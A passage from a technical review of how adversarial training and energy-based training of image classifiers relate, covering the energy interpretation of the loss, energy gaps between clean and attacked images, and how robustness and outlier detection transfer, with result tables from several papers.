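A small ReLU network can represent the last model exactly, but Hein and colleagues' theorem excludes networks with such flat outer parts. Training may find a different solution, such as a logit that falls in a straight line from 3 at $x=1$ to 0 at $x=10$ and keeps falling. The network would then be undecided at the penalised point but 97% confident in class A at $x=20$. A penalty at one point can therefore move the false certainty elsewhere, and finding it again requires a new search on the updated network.

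The example also shows that the two kinds of training need not conflict. One constrains the function near $-1$ and $1$ and the other constrains it far from those points, so a flexible enough model can satisfy both. In a real network, however, the same weights determine the output everywhere, so training in one region can improve or worsen the output in the other.

### Adversarial training as energy shaping

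Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, set out to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can produce recognisable images. They rewrote the classification loss in terms of two energies. The joint energy of an input and a label is minus that label's logit, $E(x,y)=-f_y(x)$, and $E(x)$ is the usual energy of the input alone. Then

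$$-\log p(y\mid x)=E(x,y)-E(x).$$

When the true class has the largest logit, this is Liu and colleagues' identity for confidence with the signs reversed.

Adversarial training searches near a real image for a point with high joint energy, then updates the weights to lower that energy. Energy-based training instead raises the energy of low-energy points, wherever its sampling chains find them. Zhu and colleagues argue that both methods leave the real images in a smooth region of low energy, which is why a search for lower energy on either kind of network can end at a realistic image.

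Jiang and colleagues describe the two strategies as comparable and contrastive, meaning that each lowers one energy while raising another. The gradients make the comparison exact. For a perturbed image $\tilde x$ with true label $y$, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta E(\tilde x,y)-\sum_{k}p(k\mid\tilde x)\,\nabla_\theta E(\tilde x,k).$$

For JEM's density term, it is

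$$\nabla_\theta E(x)-\mathbb E_{x'\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x')\big].$$

The gradients for adversarial training and for training on samples from the energy function both subtract an average, weighted by the model's own probabilities, from a term for the data. Adversarial training averages over labels for a fixed image, while training on samples averages over whole images. Ordinary classification training also averages over labels, so adversarial training changes only which images are used. It has no term that raises the energy of images far from the data.

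#### Evidence for the energy account

Zhu and colleagues first tested whether raising the joint energy is enough to fool a classifier. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. Accuracy fell from 94.39% to 0.12% when the attack raised the full loss, and to 0.11% when it raised only the joint energy. The two attacks were also about equally effective on CIFAR-100.

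During 50 epochs of adversarial training, each attack raised the joint energy of the images, and the weight update that followed lowered it again. The change in the energy of the input alone fluctuated around zero after each update, as one would expect from a loss that doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit.

In another experiment, they replaced the search with random noise. Ordinary classifiers trained on noisy images could also generate recognisable cars, birds and ships, but only when the noise was strong. Random noise rarely points in the direction that raises the energy fastest, so it needs to be larger to have a similar effect.

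The evidence that the energy becomes flat is more mixed. The contour plots show a single CIFAR-10 image and two random directions around it. Zhu and colleagues also computed a score from score matching, a method of fitting a density through its gradients:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12\lVert\nabla_x E\rVert^2-\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2E\Big].$$

Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered the score from 6.97 to 2.83 for the joint energy and from 23.08 to 3.12 for the energy of the input alone. The researchers interpret lower values as a closer match to the real data, but a flat energy would score 0 and a good match would score below 0. The results are therefore better evidence of flattening than of an accurate density. They also suggest that adversarial training smooths the energy of the input even though the loss does not directly control it.

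#### Later work

Yin and colleagues credit three papers with the insight that robust classifiers implicitly learn energy functions: the one by Zhu and colleagues, one by Wang and colleagues from 2022, and *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the Lens of Energy-based Models* by Mirza and colleagues (2024). According to Jiang and colleagues, Mirza and colleagues found that targeted attacks (those meant to produce a particular wrong label) affect the energy landscape differently from untargeted attacks (those meant to produce any wrong label).

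The loss formula shows why the kind of attack could matter. An attack can succeed by lowering the true class's logit, which raises the joint energy, or by raising another class's logit, which lowers the energy of the input. If logits of (5, 0, 0) become (5, 12, 0), the joint energy of the true class stays at −5, but the energy of the input falls from about −5 to −12. The altered image is then far more probable than the original under the implied density, so an adversarial example can be a low-energy input.

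Mirza and colleagues also reinterpreted TRADES as an energy-based model and developed a variant called WEAT. The quality of its samples can depend heavily on the starting points. WEAT had an FID of 30.74 with starting points based on principal component analysis, but 177.92 when Jiang and colleagues ran it from the starting points they used for their own method. Good samples from a robust classifier are therefore weak evidence that its energy is low only near real images, because the starting points may already contain much of the structure.

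### The energy gap between clean and attacked images

For six CIFAR-10 networks, Jiang and colleagues measured how much a PGD attack changed each test image's energy.

| Training | Mean energy gap | Variance of the gap | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 3.27 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.30 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 3.83 | 43.64% |
| PGD adversarial training | 1.46 | 0.83 | 55.08% |
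| TRADES | 1.01 | 0.45 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 0.31 | 68.76% |

The original table lists EB-JDAT's AutoAttack accuracy, 66.12%, in the last column, so the table here uses the PGD figure instead. The networks rank the same with either number.

JEM and SADA-JEM did not train on attacked images, yet both had a smaller gap and higher accuracy under attack than the ordinary network. Jiang and colleagues conclude that energy training implicitly brings clean and attacked images closer together, and that this explains its robustness. The first claim fits the measurements, although JEM's gap varied greatly between images.

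The second part is harder to establish. The smaller a network's gap, the higher its accuracy, without exception. A random order would produce this pattern only once in 720 times, so the relationship is probably not a coincidence. But there are at least three other ways to explain it.

One possible explanation is that the gap is a symptom of successful attacks. The table doesn't specify which energy it uses, but the accompanying plots show the joint energy, which is minus the true class's logit. Attacks often succeed by lowering that logit, which raises the energy. A network that is easy to attack would then tend to have a large gap, regardless of why it is vulnerable.

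The scale of the logits also affects the gap. If the two classes in the one-dimensional example have logits of $-wx/2$ and $wx/2$, moving the class B example from 1 to 0.5 raises its joint energy by $w/4$, which is 0.75 for a slope of 3 and 1.5 for a slope of 6. The two classifiers assign the same label to every input, so they have the same robust accuracy, but the steeper one has twice the gap. Some of the difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks may come from the scale of their logits.

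Third, a common cause may reduce both the gap and the number of successful attacks. Three of the six networks trained directly on attacked images, which could make all their outputs less sensitive to small changes. The gap would then shrink, but the smaller gap would not be what protects the network.

To test the cause directly, researchers have to change the gap while keeping the rest of the training the same. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who trained EB-JDAT with and without parts of its loss. Adding the term that narrows the gap improved accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.7 points. The term may help a little, but most of the robustness came from cross-entropy on perturbed images. Measuring the gap with and without the term would show whether the improvement came with a smaller gap.

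### From energy training to small perturbations

Energy training gives a classifier some protection against small perturbations, but the amount depends strongly on their size. At a Euclidean distance of 0.5, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 0%, while Yin and colleagues list JEM at 40.5% and adversarial training at 75.7%.

JEM loses most of its advantage when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, which allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. Under a 20-step PGD attack, Zhu and colleagues measured 6.11% accuracy for the network that Grathwohl and colleagues released, and they cite another test that gave 9.29%. Jiang and colleagues measured 7.28% under PGD and 4.28% under AutoAttack.

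The results for JEM's successors are less consistent. Under AutoAttack, Jiang and colleagues found an accuracy of 41.06% for JEM++ and 29.63% for SADA-JEM. SADA-JEM's accuracy was 14 points higher under PGD, so PGD missed many successful perturbations. Yin and colleagues list a similar accuracy for SADA-JEM, 31.93%, at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, although the test Jiang and colleagues used usually does much more damage. The two papers may have tested different versions of the network, or the attacks may have worked poorly on one of them.

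An earlier energy-based model seemed to transfer better. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) trained a separate energy function for each CIFAR-10 class and assigned each image to the class with the lowest energy. The model was not trained on adversarial examples, but it was more accurate than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network when pixel values could change by more than 13/255. However, its accuracy on clean images was only 49.6%.

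The test also gave their model some extra protection. Before classifying an image, they ran ten sampling steps from it for each class, which could undo part of the perturbation. The attack didn't account for those steps. They also tried one that did, but it was less successful. This may mean that the sampling protects the model, or that it makes the gradients too unreliable for PGD to use.

ACET provides more evidence of transfer, since it also made a classifier more robust even though it searched only around outliers. ACET trains for equal class probabilities on its samples and JEM trains for higher energy, so neither target seems essential for this effect. Both methods repeatedly search along the network's input gradients and train against the results, which may make the network less sensitive to small input changes in general.

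Adding generated samples to adversarial training did not make DAT's networks more robust. Zhu and colleagues combined the two in joint energy adversarial training (JEAT), which reached 30.55% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. They present this as an improvement on JEM's 6.11%, but it is well below the 55.08% that Jiang and colleagues measured for PGD adversarial training, perhaps because JEAT finds its perturbations with a single gradient step.

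The combination may also make training more stable and improve image quality, as Korst and Asadulaev (2022) report for a joint energy model in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*. The improvement in image quality is doubtful, though, because Yin and colleagues list an FID of 41.17 for their method, slightly worse than JEM's published 38.4.

DAT's samples did not help with ordinary image damage either. Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and compression. The mean error was 19.6% for adversarial training and 19.8% for DAT with 40 search steps. DAT's error rose to 21.8% with 50 steps.

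### From adversarial training to unfamiliar inputs

Transfer in the other direction would require adversarial training alone to reduce false certainty on inputs unlike the training data. Most of the evidence on unaltered outliers is against this. In Augustin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered the mean AUROC, and larger training perturbations lowered it further.

*Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* contains a similar comparison for four architectures. The table gives the mean AUROC of ordinary networks, and then of networks trained partly on images altered by a single gradient step.

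| Architecture | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 92.1% / 94.8% | 91.2% / 90.5% | 82.6% / 81.0% |
| VGG19 | 92.0% / 97.3% | 88.2% / 80.5% | 76.1% / 73.8% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.7% / 95.3% | 88.7% / 80.1% | 74.4% / 71.4% |
| DenseNet100 | 91.3% / 90.1% | 90.8% / 88.7% | 83.0% / 81.0% |

Detection became worse in ten of the twelve cases. Both improvements were on SVHN, where the training images are house numbers and the outliers are photographs. A single gradient step is a weak form of adversarial training, and the test sets include the shrunken images that may contain resizing errors. But the results agree with what Augustin and colleagues found for stronger attacks.

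AUROC measures how well confidence separates real images from outliers, so it does not show whether confidence rose or fell. Suppose adversarial training lowers typical confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 on real images and from 0.70 to 0.65 on outliers. The classifier is now less confident about outliers, but they are harder to tell apart from real images. The AUROC results are therefore evidence that adversarial training does not improve outlier detection, but they do not prove that it makes a network more confident about unfamiliar inputs.

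Adversarial training helps when someone alters the outliers to raise the network's confidence. Yin and colleagues' comparison uses CIFAR-10 as the training set and confidence as the score, and it includes figures for JEM that Augustin and colleagues measured. Each cell gives the AUROC for unaltered outliers, followed by the AUROC for outliers altered by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.

| Test outliers | JEM | Adversarial training |
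|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.6% / 19.2% | 87.6% / 63.6% |
| SVHN | 89.3% / 7.3% | 96.3% / 83.1% |
| Uniform noise | 11.8% / 2.5% | 85.0% / 79.0% |

JEM and the adversarially trained network detected outliers equally well on unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs. After the search altered the photographs, JEM was usually more confident about them than about real test images, while the adversarially trained network still ranked most of them correctly. This comparison did not include an ordinary network. Augustin and colleagues did include one, and also found that adversarial training greatly raised AUROC on altered outliers.

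The main property that transfers is therefore stability. Adversarial training makes it harder for a small change to raise confidence, even around images not used in training. If the network is already confident about an unfamiliar image, this stability does not lower its confidence and may even preserve the mistake, as it did in Borji's experiment with photographs altered until people could rarely recognise them.
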